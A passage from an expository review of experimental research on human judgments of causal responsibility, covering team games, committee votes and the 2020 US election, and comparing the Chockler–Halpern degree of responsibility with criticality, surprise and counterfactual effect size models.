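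The same reasoning applies to the firing squad with ten live rounds. The prisoner survives only if all ten hold their fire, so each man's restraint has criticality 1. If people judge the squad as they judge these games, they should hold each marksman much more responsible than his degree of responsibility of 1/10 suggests.

### Expected credit

If people use criticality, one can ask them for it directly and find out how they work it out. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, compared the formula and the sharing rule with three measures that look ahead to the result:

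- *Expected credit* is the probability that, if the team wins, it would have lost had the member failed.
- *Expected blame* is the probability that, if the team loses, it would have won had the member succeeded.
- The *chance of being pivotal* averages the two, weighted by how likely the team is to win or lose.

If players A and B each have an even chance of succeeding, there are four equally likely outcomes. When one success is enough, the team wins in three of them, and A is pivotal in only one of those wins, so A's expected credit is 1/3. When both must succeed, the team wins in only one outcome, and A is pivotal in it, so A's expected credit is 1. The values swap for expected blame, which is 1 when one success is enough and 1/3 when both must succeed.

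Expected credit, the formula and the sharing rule fit the criticality ratings from the 2013 experiment equally well, but two new experiments separated them. In the first, 40 people recruited online rated how critical players were in three-person quiz teams, on a scale from 0 to 20. One team won if either A succeeded or both B and C did. The sharing rule gives A and B 1/2 each, the formula gives them 3/4 and 1/3, and expected credit gives them 3/5 and 1/5. Participants gave A a mean rating of 17.2 and B 12.0, which counts against the sharing rule. Individual ratings followed the models less closely than the averages did. For 17 of the 40 participants, the best fit was a model that predicts the same rating for every player.

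The second experiment varied players' skill. For each of 24 teams, 70 students at University College London saw how often each player had succeeded in ten practice rounds. They estimated the team's chance of winning, then rated how critical each player was from 0 to 10. Suppose a team needs A and either B or C, and A succeeds 70% of the time and B 30%. The formula gives C a criticality of 0.7 however good C is, because it compares what happens if C succeeds with what happens if C fails. C's expected credit rises with C's skill, from 0.19 if C succeeds 10% of the time to 0.54 at 50% and 0.68 at 90%. In teams where others could replace C, ratings of C also rose with C's skill, by about 0.43 points for each extra success in practice.

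| Measure | Correlation, 2013 teams | Correlation, quiz teams | Correlation, varied skill | Participants it fitted best, varied skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected credit | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 50 |
| Formula | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Sharing rule | 0.97 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Chance of being pivotal | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 9 |
| Expected blame | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 3 |

(The same rating for every player fitted the other five participants best.)

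Expected blame does even worse than the table suggests, because it scored 0.10 for the 2013 teams only after its predictions were reversed, which Gerstenberg and colleagues allowed. Combining blame with credit, as the chance of being pivotal does, gives much worse predictions than credit alone.

Expected credit still fails to match some of the participants' ratings. In a team of three where one success is enough, it gives each player 0.22 if they all succeed 30% of the time, but only 0.06 if they all succeed 70% of the time, because a skilled team is more likely to have more successes than it needs. Participants rated the players about equally critical in both teams. A simpler rule, in which a player's importance is their share of the team's skill, would predict that result, but Gerstenberg and colleagues did not test such a rule.

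It is also unclear why people ignore blame. Gerstenberg and colleagues asked how critical a player was for the team's "result", but in a game show people may take this to mean winning. The researchers suggest that the focus on success might weaken when neither outcome is clearly the good one. This focus may also depend on the question. When the researchers asked another group how much effort each player would make, people expected weaker players to try harder than stronger ones in teams where all must succeed. That fits the overall chance of being pivotal better than it fits expected credit.

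### A second ingredient or the wrong count?

One reason to treat criticality separately from pivotality is that people distinguish them in real cases. In 2012, Robert McDonald tied with Olivia Ballou for a council seat in Walton, Kentucky, with 669 votes each, and then lost the coin toss. Ten minutes before the polls closed, his wife Katie had offered to run over and vote, but he told her that one vote wouldn't matter. Her decision not to vote was pivotal, but nobody had expected it to be, and he said he didn't blame her. Lagnado and Gerstenberg compare this with the philosopher Nicole Vincent's distinction between what someone caused and what their role required of them. Criticality covers only part of a role, since a wife might have a duty to vote for her husband even if his seat were safe.

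People also differ in how much weight they give each factor. When Lagnado and Gerstenberg fitted separate weights for each participant, some judged only by criticality and others only by closeness. Both are reasonable. A player can't control whether teammates succeed, so it seems unfair to blame the player more when they do. But someone who wants to know why the team lost has to look at what happened, and "A failed" is a better explanation when everyone else succeeded.

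The results for machines make it harder to interpret criticality as a role. A machine part has no duties and can't try harder, yet criticality had a larger average weight for machine parts (0.55) than for players in the original game (0.42). Lagnado and Gerstenberg reply that machines have norms too, because we expect their parts to work. Two other results suggest that 1/(k + 1) may not be one of the quantities people combine. The weight has to change between sets of rounds, and the model fits only slightly worse when the but-for test replaces the count of changes.

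Chockler and Halpern already had a measure that looks ahead, the degree of blame. Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe it as the expected chance of being pivotal, which would make it 1/2 in both two-person teams. But the definition averages degrees of responsibility, including fractions. If A fails and B has an even chance, A's degree of blame for a loss is:

- One-needed team: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, because the team loses only if B fails too, and A is then pivotal.
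- All-needed team: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, because the team loses either way, and A is pivotal only if B succeeds.

So the degree of blame predicts the reversal without a second component, but it fails in other cases. For a player who succeeds, the same calculation gives 3/4 in the one-needed team and 1/2 in the all-needed team, although people give more credit in the all-needed team. The calculation also leaves out what the other players actually did, so it can't explain why A's rating rose from 48 to 90 when the team's rule stayed the same.

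A better single measure would have to depend on both what was likely beforehand and what happened. The *Supplementary Information for* "Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection" describes one that samples alternatives to the actual events. It reproduces the effects of both criticality and closeness without calculating either, but its predictions vary less with criticality than people's ratings do.

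## Committees voting on a policy: decisive votes and surprising ones

Every player in the team games was trying to succeed, so a poor result was not a betrayal. Voters choose a side, and people often expect them to choose a particular one. In 2016 Christopher Suprun, a Republican presidential elector from Texas, refused to vote for Donald Trump, who had won the state. His party colleagues were furious, even though Trump still became president. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends only on the votes and the voting rule, so it assigns Suprun's vote the same responsibility as a Democratic elector's vote against Trump. Experiments with imaginary committees tested whether people also judge expected and unexpected votes alike.

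### 170 committees

*Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, 2015) reports an experiment with 208 participants recruited online. In the scenarios, committees whose members were Republicans or Democrats voted on a policy that one of the parties supported. The researchers varied the committee's size (three or five members), the members' parties, their votes and the number of yes votes needed to pass the policy. They excluded combinations in which most members voted against their own party, which left 170 situations.

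Each participant saw 17 of these and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a member was for the policy passing or failing. Participants judged only members whose vote matched the result. If both parties had such members, participants judged one from each. This gave 250 mean ratings, each from about 21 people.

Suppose two Democrats and a Republican vote on a policy that the Democrats support and that needs two yes votes. One Democrat votes yes, and the other Democrat and the Republican vote no. The policy fails by one vote, so under the threshold formula each no voter has degree of responsibility 1. In a committee of five, the degree can be as low as 1/5, for example when all five vote yes and only one yes vote is needed.

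Ratings rose with the degree of responsibility at every threshold, whether the policy passed or failed. But members with the same degree got different ratings. People rated pivotal members of a committee that passed the policy highest when one yes vote was enough, and those of a committee that rejected it highest when all five yes votes were necessary.

### Standing alone

These two cases have something in common, which is that the pivotal member voted differently from everyone else. If a policy needs T yes votes from N members and just passes, exactly T members voted yes, so the share of the committee that voted the same way as a pivotal member is T/N. If it just fails, T − 1 members voted yes, and the share that voted no is (N − T + 1)/N. In a committee of five:

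| Yes votes required | Share voting yes when the policy just passes | Share voting no when it just fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 |

Every member counted in this table has a degree of responsibility of 1. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum call the share *situational normality*, because a vote seems more normal when others voted the same way. They also measured *dispositional normality*, which is 1 if a member voted as their party would want and 0 otherwise.

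Criticality, which measures importance before the outcome is known and worked well for teams, can't explain the pattern. It is highest when a policy needs every vote, so it predicts higher ratings at a threshold of five whether the policy passes or fails, but people gave higher ratings at that threshold only when the policy had failed.

The researchers then fitted three regressions to the 250 mean ratings. The table lists the points each factor adds to a rating as that factor goes from 0 to 1, and R² is the proportion of the variation in ratings that the factors explain together.

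| Factor | With criticality | With normality | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 24.1 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Criticality | −1.2 (not significant) | – | 6.7 |
| Voting with one's party | – | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Share voting the same way | – | −26.8 | −27.0 |
| Policy passed | – | – | 8.9 |
| R² | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The share of members who voted the same way has a surprisingly large effect. In a committee of five, both this share and the degree of responsibility range from 1/5 to 1. In the last regression, the difference between the two ends of that range is about 22 points for the share and only 12 for the degree.

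Party made much less difference. When a policy failed, people held members who voted no slightly more responsible if their party supported the policy. When a policy passed, the members' party made no significant difference. Gerstenberg and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry. Suppose one yes vote is enough to pass a policy. Jack, whose party supports it, has a 75% chance of voting yes, and Bill, from the other party, has a 25% chance. Jack's criticality is then 0.75 and Bill's is 0.25. If both vote no, Jack should be rated more responsible, because he was more critical and his vote was less expected. If both vote yes, Jack was still more critical but Bill's vote was less expected, so the two effects work against each other.

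Other things being equal, people also gave about nine points more to members who had voted a policy through than to members who had blocked one. The formal degree of responsibility is the same in both cases. People may have rated the yes voters higher because a yes vote suggests real support, whereas a no vote may come from someone with no strong opinion.

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum found a correlation of 0.79 between the full regression's predictions and people's 250 separate ratings (R² = 0.62). The correlation rose to 0.95 when they averaged the ratings into 20 groups by the member's degree of responsibility, the member's party and whether the policy had passed. Averaging removes much of the noise, but also real differences between committees in the same group, such as how many members voted the same way. The 0.95 shows that the regression gets the broad trends right, but 0.79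 is the relevant figure for predicting how responsible people will hold a member of a particular committee.

### A good save and a lucky guess

The regressions don't explain why an unexpected vote should make anyone more responsible. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, in *Lucky or clever?* (2018), suggest that people consider two things, what an action reveals about the person and what it did to the outcome. They add the two together:

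responsibility = a + w₁ × (change in expectations) + w₂ × (degree of responsibility)

The change in expectations is how much better or worse we expect the person to do in future after seeing the action and its result. The constants a, w₁ and w₂ convert everything to the scale that participants used.

In their first experiment, 83 people judged either goalkeepers or game-show contestants. Each goalkeeper knew which corner a striker usually aimed for and had to choose where to dive. Each contestant saw a spinner with two colours and had to bet on one. The chance that the choice would succeed was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. When the choice failed, participants blamed both goalkeepers and contestants more if it had been unlikely to work. When it succeeded, they gave goalkeepers more credit for saving a shot to the unlikely corner, but gave contestants less credit for winning on the unlikely colour.

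So the effect of surprise on credit depends on what could explain the surprise. Gerstenberg and colleagues model this with three types of player. Skilled players can sense what is about to happen, average players go by the odds, and unskilled players think they can sense what will happen but tend to get it wrong. All three sometimes choose the option they think is less likely to succeed. With the amount of randomness that best fits the data, a skilled player picks the successful option 82% of the time and an unskilled one 18%. An average player picks the option with a 20% chance of success 29% of the time and the one with an 80% chance 71% of the time.

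If the three types are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a goalkeeper who saves a shot to the 20% corner a 63% chance of being skilled. After a save in the 80% corner, the chance is only 48%, because an average goalkeeper would often have dived there too. The surprising save therefore looks clever, but the same reasoning makes a surprising win on a spinner look foolish if nobody can foresee where the spinner will stop. If players are equally likely to be average or unskilled, a contestant who wins on the 20% colour has a 39% chance of being unskilled, compared with 20% for one who wins on the 80% colour.

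In a second experiment, 82 people learned about the three types and judged which type each player was. After an unexpected success, they thought on average that a goalkeeper was 62% likely to be skilled and a contestant 51%. Participants who believed contestants could be skilled gave them more credit for unlikely wins, and those who doubted it gave less, so credit for contestants no longer depended on the odds overall.

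A third experiment, with 41 people, varied whether the choice was pivotal. A gardener chose between a fertiliser with a 30% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 70% chance, and participants learned whether the flower would have grown with the other one. People gave the gardener more credit or blame when the other fertiliser would have changed the result, especially if the gardener had picked the one with the 30% chance.

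Across the last two experiments, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.86 for both parts together, 0.70 for the change in expectations alone and 0.63 for the degree of responsibility alone, so both parts clearly help predict the ratings. But these experiments do not test the formula 1/(k + 1), because the degree took only two values, 1 and 1/2. Any number below 1 for the gardeners who were not pivotal would have fitted equally well.

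### Asking about surprise and importance

The committee experiment had not directly measured how surprising a member's vote was or how important it was for the result. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) asked 40 new participants to judge both for 27 five-member committees.

To predict surprise, Langenhoff and colleagues assume that a member votes yes with a probability halfway between the party's support for the policy and the quality of the policy. Before anyone votes, this probability is about 0.58 for a member of the supporting party and 0.42 for a member of the opposing party. Other members' votes then provide evidence about both the policy and the parties. If four members of the opposing party have all voted no, a fifth member's chance of voting yes falls to 0.36, so a yes from that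 member has a surprise of 0.64. If one of the four voted yes, the surprise is 0.60, and people's ratings reflected even this small difference.

They predict importance from the degree of responsibility and the number of *causes*, by which they mean members whose votes matched the result.

| Rating | Factors used | Correlation with mean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Party and the others' votes | 0.98 |
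| Surprise | Party only | 0.95 |
| Importance | Degree of responsibility and number of causes | 0.92 |
| Importance | Degree of responsibility only | 0.88 |
| Importance | Number of causes only | 0.54 |

The fuller model also better predicted ratings that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. According to that model, a pivotal vote is about 22 points more important when it is the only yes vote than when it is one of five necessary ones.

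The paper's second experiment is a reanalysis of the 2015 experiment. It shared 24 committees with the first, so Langenhoff and colleagues could use one group's ratings of surprise and importance to predict another group's ratings of responsibility. Surprise and importance together correlated 0.86 with responsibility. Responsibility rose by 0.43 points for each extra point of importance and by 0.14 for each extra point of surprise. This is a stricter test than a regression on the researchers' own factors, because the people who rated surprise and importance never saw the question about responsibility.

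For all 250 ratings, they had to go back to calculated values:

| Factors used | Correlation with mean responsibility ratings |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.29 |
| Degree of responsibility and number of causes | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.77 |
| All three, and whether the policy passed | 0.81 |

Adding surprise improved predictions of individual participants' ratings by a clear margin, but it raised the correlation with the mean ratings by only 0.01.

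This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 analysis, in which normality raised R² from 0.33 to 0.54, until one sees that the researchers had reclassified their strongest factor. For a member whose vote matched the result, the number of causes is the share of members who voted the same way multiplied by the size of the committee. The researchers treated a large share in 2015 as a sign that the vote was normal, which concerns what the vote reveals about the person, but in 2021 they treated it as making the vote one cause among many, which concerns what the vote did. The estimated effects are also similar. Dividing the 2015 effect of 27 points by five gives 5.4 points for each extra member of a five-person committee, close to the 2021 estimate of 5.7 points for each extra cause.

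The later reading looks better. The share and the number differ only when committees differ in size, since three out of three and five out of five are the same share. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an R² of about 0.58, so the number of causes and the degree of responsibility together explain more than the degree and both kinds of normality did in 2015. People also took the number of causes into account when they rated importance, where the question was not about the voter's character. If the later reading is right, most of what looked like an effect of unexpected votes was diffusion of responsibility, and the effect of surprise itself is small.

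### Fonts and corporal punishment

The policy these committees voted on was never specified. Langenhoff and colleagues expected character to matter more, and causal contribution less, if the policy was morally bad. In their third experiment, the committee always passed the policy, which either changed the font of government documents to Arial or brought back corporal punishment in schools. They had 236 participants after excluding people who failed a check, did not see the font change as neutral, or did not see corporal punishment as bad. Some participants rated how responsible each yes voter was, and others rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment.

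| Question | Mean rating | Estimated effect of the degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the new font | 66 | 38 |
| Responsible for corporal punishment | 78 | 9 (range includes 0) |
| Wrong to vote for corporal punishment | 89 | 0 |

The last row makes sense, because a vote for hitting children is no less wrong when four other people also vote for it. The middle row matches the researchers' prediction, but it could also arise because ratings that start near the top of the scale have less room to rise when a vote becomes decisive. The experiment did not measure how surprising the votes were, so it can't show that character became the main influence on the ratings.

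The fourth experiment asked 50 people everything at once. Each of them judged 24 policies, from larger public dustbins to lying about an oil leak that was poisoning the drinking water. For each policy they rated how bad it was, then how important and surprising one member's yes vote was, how responsible that member was for the policy passing, and how wrong the vote was. The policies always needed two yes votes from five members and got between two and five. Averaging the published means for each number of votes gives:

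| Yes votes | Degree of responsibility | Equal share | Mean importance | Mean responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 88 | 87 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 53 | 61 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 48 | 55 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 37 | 49 |

This is probably the report's best evidence so far for the formula itself. The first surplus vote lowers ratings the most, and later ones lower them less, as 1/(k + 1) predicts, whereas in the dot-clicking game the largest drop came last. A but-for test can't explain why ratings keep falling after the first surplus vote. Equal shares of a fixed amount of responsibility are harder to rule out, because they also fall fastest at the start. With the top and bottom ratings fixed, the degree of responsibility predicts 61 and 53 for the two rows in between, and equal shares predict 66 and 55. The formula does a little better, but with a constant threshold the number of causes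 always rises with k.

Ratings don't always fall this steeply. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others* (2026), had 50 people judge clubs of five members that decided by majority. Going from three yes votes to five lowers the degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/3, yet each extra vote lowered ratings by only 0.07 on a ten-point scale. Some members in these clubs could see how others had voted, and people seem to have focused on that. Members who knew others could see their vote were rated 8.3, compared with 7.6 for those who voted independently. In Langenhoff and colleagues' fourth experiment, by contrast, people rated the importance of a vote on the same screen as responsibility, which may have drawn more attention to the margin.

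### Responsible or wrong

The same 50 participants rated responsibility and wrongness very differently. When a committee member and one other person voted for the Arial font, participants held that member highly responsible (88) but saw almost nothing wrong with the vote (11). They thought it very wrong (95) to vote for a law against employing disabled people, but when all five members voted for it, participants held each member only moderately responsible (56).

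Across the 24 policies, responsibility correlated 0.99 with importance and 0.41 with surprise. Wrongness correlated −0.03 with importance and 0.78 with surprise. The pattern also held for individuals. Importance alone best accounted for 31 participants' responsibility ratings, and 11 participants used both importance and surprise. Surprise alone best accounted for 32 participants' wrongness ratings.

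Surprise in this experiment was mostly a sign that the policy was bad. People were surprised when anyone voted for a bad policy, so surprise correlated 0.83 with how bad the policy was, and badness correlated 0.96 with wrongness. If we hold badness constant, the correlation between surprise and wrongness practically disappears, so these results don't show that surprise makes a vote wrong.

The predicted shift in responsibility ratings mostly failed to appear. Importance mattered as much for bad policies as for neutral ones. Langenhoff and colleagues say that surprise didn't matter more for bad policies either, but their own estimates suggest that it did, slightly. An extra point of surprise added about 0.09 points of responsibility for a bad policy and 0.01 for a neutral one, and the range for the difference excludes zero. (They describe the effect they had predicted as negative, but with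 their coding of the policies it should be positive, as it was.)

They suggest that the wording may explain why the third experiment came out differently. Participants in that experiment judged how responsible someone was for "corporal punishment being introduced in schools", which people may take as a moral question. The question in the fourth experiment mentioned only the policy passing, which sounds like a causal question.

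### Does surprise belong in the measure?

One way to include surprise is to rank contingencies by normality, as Halpern and Hitchcock do. Suppose a policy passes by one vote, with yes votes from a loyal member of the supporting party and a rebel from the other party. If members normally vote with their party, changing the rebel's vote leads to a more normal world, so the rebel keeps a degree of responsibility of 1. Changing the loyal member's vote leads to a less normal world, so that contingency doesn't count and the loyal member's degree drops to 0. People's judgments of the two don't differ nearly this much. Party made no significant difference when policies passed, and voting with one's party lowered ratings by less than four points in the regressions. A strict cut-off is much too strong for these votes, though a weaker use of normality might fit people's judgments.

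Adding a term for surprise avoids the cut-off but creates other problems. In the spinner game, an unexpected choice can lower someone's credit, so the term would need a different sign in different games. It also favours people with bad reputations. Suppose two members vote for corporal punishment, one who has campaigned for it for years and one whom nobody expected to support it. The campaigner's vote is less surprising, so with everything else equal, the formula assigns the campaigner less responsibility for the result. Langenhoff and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which a reviewer raised. Comparing both members with a reasonable person, instead of with their own past behaviour, would remove the difference, but none of these experiments shows which comparison people make.

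A better reason to leave surprise out is that it concerns what a vote reveals about the voter's loyalty or judgment, which is worth knowing before the next election whether or not the vote changed anything in this one. People do consider both what a vote reveals and whether it changed the outcome when they decide how to treat a voter. In Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues' *Blame and praise* (2024), five voters chose in turn how to divide money, and the people affected rewarded and punished them mainly for what they had chosen and whether the decision was pivotal. But using two judgments to set a reward doesn't make them the same judgment, and the ratings of wrongness suggest that people can separate them when asked.

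Suprun's degree of responsibility for a Trump defeat is 0, because Trump won. His colleagues were still angry about what they had learned about him from his vote.

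## Which states decided the 2020 US election: imagining likely alternatives instead of counting changes

Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election with 306 electoral votes, 36 more than he needed. In almost every state the winner takes all the electoral votes, so we can treat the states as voters who cast different numbers of votes. California's 55 votes were pivotal, so its degree of responsibility for Biden's victory is 1. New York's 29 would have been pivotal if Trump had won one more state, such as Georgia, so its degree is 1/2. Vermont's 3 would have been pivotal if Trump had won two more states, such as Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so its degree is 1/3.

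But Americans who had followed the election rated Georgia, Arizona and even Wisconsin, which has less than a fifth of California's votes, as more important than California. Their ratings probably differ from the degree of responsibility because that measure ignores how likely each change was, and nobody expected Biden to lose California.

### Rating 26 victories

In *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, Quillien and Barlev (2022) surveyed 207 people about a month after the election. They kept only those who said they had followed it closely and who passed a short quiz on US politics. Participants saw a map of the results that did not show how many electoral votes each state had. For each of the 25 states that Biden won, and for Washington, D.C., they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that he won the presidency because he won there.

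The degree of responsibility correlated only 0.36 with the mean ratings, which was not statistically significant. It takes just three values in this election, so it can't separate Georgia from Illinois, a safe Democratic state. (The *Supplementary Information for ‘Causal judgment in the wild’* gives 1/2 to every state with seven or more votes, apart from California. But losing New York and a seven-vote state would have left Biden with exactly 270, still enough to win, so Connecticut and Oregon should get 1/3.)

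Politics made little difference to the ranking. Most of the 29 Trump voters in the sample thought Biden's victory was illegitimate, and they gave lower ratings overall, but their average ratings correlated 0.97 with those of Biden voters.

### The effect size model

Quillien and Barlev predicted the ratings with the *counterfactual effect size model*, which Quillien had proposed in 2020. It scores a cause by how strongly it goes with the outcome across many imagined alternatives. For the alternatives, they used simulated elections from two forecasts, 40,000 from FiveThirtyEight and 80,000 from *The Economist*. Likely results appear often in these simulations and unlikely ones seldom. The score for a state is calculated in four steps:

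1. Take each simulated election and make a twin of it. In the twin, redraw the result in that state at random, using Biden's overall chance of winning there, and leave every other state alone.
2. Keep the pairs in which the state's result differs.
3. Find the proportion of these pairs in which the presidency changes hands too.
4. Multiply this proportion by the standard deviation of the state's result and divide by the standard deviation of the national result.

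For any cause C and outcome E, the formula is

causal strength = average of (ΔE/ΔC) × σ_C/σ_E,

where ΔC and ΔE are the differences between the twins and σ is a standard deviation. For something that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)).

The last step lowers California's score. FiveThirtyEight gave Biden an 89% chance of winning the presidency, so σ_E is 0.31. If his chance in California was 99.9%, σ_C is 0.03, and California's score can't exceed about 0.10, even if the state decides the presidency in every pair. In Georgia his chance was 58%, so σ_C is 0.49, and Georgia would reach 0.10 by deciding the presidency in about 6% of its pairs.

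| Measure | Correlation with mean ratings, *The Economist* | Correlation with mean ratings, FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size model | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Necessity–sufficiency model | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Power-PC | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Delta-P | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Degree of responsibility (uses no forecast) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The necessity–sufficiency model combines whether Biden in fact needed the state with how often winning it would have turned a defeat into a victory. Quillien and Barlev could calculate it for only 12 of the 26 places using one forecast and 21 using the other, because the rest had too few simulations in which Biden lost both the state and the presidency. The effect size model still did better on those subsets, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. Delta-P is the difference between Biden's chances of winning the presidency when he wins a state and when he loses it. Power-PC, a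 rescaled version of Delta-P, comes from research on how people learn general causal rules.

People's ratings depended on the size of a state, but more on how likely Biden was to lose it. Biden's chance of winning a state, as forecast by FiveThirtyEight, had a standardised effect of −0.69 on the ratings, while the state's number of electoral votes had an effect of 0.41. The corresponding effects on the degree of responsibility were 0.01 and 0.90.

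This doesn't show that participants simulated elections in their heads. Georgia, Arizona and Nevada dominated the news while officials were still counting, so participants may have been repeating what commentators had told them. Quillien and Barlev reply that repeating commentary wouldn't explain why people treat a prediction that a state will matter as a reason to call it a cause afterwards. They also point to experiments with simple games, where participants had no commentary to repeat. The election is a slightly unfair test of Chockler and Halpern's measure, since people don't blame or praise a state for its size, and participants rated causation rather than responsibility.

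The data also don't show how carefully people separate one state's effect from another's. In FiveThirtyEight's simulations, Wisconsin and Michigan usually went to the same candidate, with a correlation of 0.79. The twins prevent Wisconsin from getting credit for Michigan's effect on the election. But a simpler version without twins, which correlates each state's result with the national one, fitted the mean ratings about as well (0.74 and 0.80).

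### An unlikely yes and a likely one

When nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, the effect size model gives exactly the ordinary correlation between them, as the *Supplementary Information for ‘When do we think that X caused Y?’* proves. This makes small votes easy to work out. Suppose Ada votes yes with probability a and Ben, independently, with probability b. Ada's score for the policy passing is:

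- √((1 − a)b/(1 − ab)) if the policy needs both votes;
- √(a(1 − b)/(a + b − ab)) if one vote is enough.

Suppose Ada has a 20% chance of voting yes and Ben has an 80% chance, and both vote yes. If the policy needs both votes, Ada scores 0.87 and Ben 0.22, because Ben was probably going to vote yes anyway and the result mostly depended on her. If one vote is enough, the scores swap, because Ben's likely yes would usually have passed the policy without her. Under each rule, Ada and Ben have the same degree of responsibility.

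People's judgments reverse in the same way. When an outcome needs two events, they usually pick the less likely one as the cause, and when either one is enough, they pick the more likely one. This may partly explain why party loyalty mattered so little in the committee experiments, which averaged over voting rules that should push the effect of an unexpected vote in opposite directions.

So far the alternatives depend only on what was likely beforehand. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, argue that people also favour alternatives close to what happened. They borrow a rule that Lucas and Charles Kemp had developed for "what if" questions. For each event, we copy what actually happened with probability s, and otherwise draw it afresh from its prior probability. An event that happened therefore appears in the alternatives with probability

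s + (1 − s) × prior probability,

and an event that didn't happen appears with probability (1 − s) × prior probability. The value of s that best fitted their new experiments was 0.73.

Take a committee of three that needs two yes votes. The members' chances of voting yes are 5%, 50% and 95%, and all three vote yes. With s = 0.73, they vote yes in 74.35%, 86.5% and 98.65% of the alternatives. The middle member is decisive when exactly one of the others votes yes, which has probability 0.7435 × 0.0135 + 0.2565 × 0.9865 = 0.263. The policy passes in 96.1% of the alternatives. The middle member's score is therefore

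0.263 × √(0.865 × 0.135)/√(0.961 × 0.039) = 0.46.

Quillien and Lucas turned this case into a game. A player drew one ball from each of three urns and needed at least two coloured balls to win. Each urn's chance of giving a coloured ball matched one member's chance of voting yes. Participants rated from 1 to 9 to what extent the player won because of each draw. One group saw the player draw three coloured balls. Another group saw the player draw a black ball from the urn most likely to give a coloured one, so both of the other draws were necessary for the win.

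| What happened | Chance of success | Degree of responsibility | Effect size, s = 0.73 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeeded | 5% | 1/2 | 0.33 | 5.52 |
| | 50% | 1/2 | 0.46 | 6.52 |
| | 95% | 1/2 | 0.19 | 5.12 |
| Only the first two succeeded | 5% | 1 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 6.36 |

The degree of responsibility predicts that both remaining draws should get higher ratings once they become pivotal. The unlikely draw's rating rose by about two points, but the 50% draw's rating didn't rise. The effect size model predicts both results. Its correlation with the five means was 0.99, though Quillien and Lucas had chosen s partly to fit those means. With s set to 0, which makes the model ignore what actually happened, the correlation fell to 0.25.

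The model did less well in a game that required one ball of each of two colours. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the mean ratings, compared with 0.98 for the necessity–sufficiency model.

Probability doesn't always matter this much. In a pinball game, a top flipper sent the ball to one of two lower flippers, which directed it into a winning bucket. The 357 participants rated the top flipper's contribution at 7.11 if the unused lower flipper was pointing away from a bucket and 4.95 if it was pointing towards one. The degree of responsibility also falls between these cases, from 1 to 1/2. The flippers' usual directions, which the count of changes ignores, mattered much less. Ratings were about 0.2 points higher if the unused flipper usually pointed away from a bucket. When it was in fact pointing away, ratings were also about 0.3 points higher if the top flipper seldom sent the ball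 in the direction it did.

### The team games again

Quillien and Lucas argue that people needn't work out pivotality and criticality separately, although the 2013 team experiment had suggested that they do. Imagining alternatives close to what happened gives more weight to actions that were pivotal, while imagining a wider range gives more weight to actions that usually matter. For example, when all four chefs in the cooking contest fail, the effect size model gives the dessert chef 0.17 and a starter chef 0.08, without counting any routes.

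To test this, Quillien and Lucas reanalysed the ratings from all four team experiments. In their supplementary information, they assume that each player had a 50% chance of success, because participants had not learned how good the players were. They left out one case at a time, fitted the models to the rest and used them to predict the missing rating.

| Experiment | Error, effect size model | Error, pivotality and criticality |
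|---|---|---|
| Cooking contest | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Dot clicking, same rule | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Dot clicking, new rule | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2013 teams | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The effect size model has a lower error every time, but only the second difference is large. It also fails on the two-person teams that led researchers to criticality in the first place:

| Team | What happened | Degree of responsibility | Effect size, s = 0.73 | Rank of people's rating |
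|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-needed | Both succeeded | 1/2 | 0.34 | Lowest |
| One-needed | Both failed | 1 | 0.68 | Third |
| All-needed | Both failed | 1/2 | 0.34 | Second |
| All-needed | Both succeeded | 1 | 0.68 | Highest |

When both players fail, people hold each of them more responsible in the all-needed team. The effect size model, like the degree of responsibility, predicts the opposite. In most of the alternatives close to what happened, the partner still fails, so one player's success would usually make a one-needed team succeed but not an all-needed one. At s = 0 the two failures tie at 0.58, and any higher value of s puts them in the wrong order. The re-analysis shows that a single calculation can match the overall fit of two separate ones, but that calculation does not explain the reversal.

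### Forecasts, samples and witnesses

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires only the voting rule, the votes and a list of allowed changes. The effect size model also requires a probability for every event and a value for s. Two professional forecasts supplied the probabilities for the election, but most events have no forecast, and a researcher who picks the probabilities after seeing people's ratings has a lot of freedom to make the model fit them.

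The model also relies on a definition like Halpern's to determine whether something was a cause at all. Billy's throw is correlated with the bottle breaking across the imagined alternatives, so the model would give it a positive score even though Suzy's stone arrived first. Quillien and Lucas say their model applies only after people have ruled out events like Billy's throw. The model also scores events one at a time, whereas *Plural Causes* argues that people can pick out several events together as the cause, as when someone credits Biden's victory to Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

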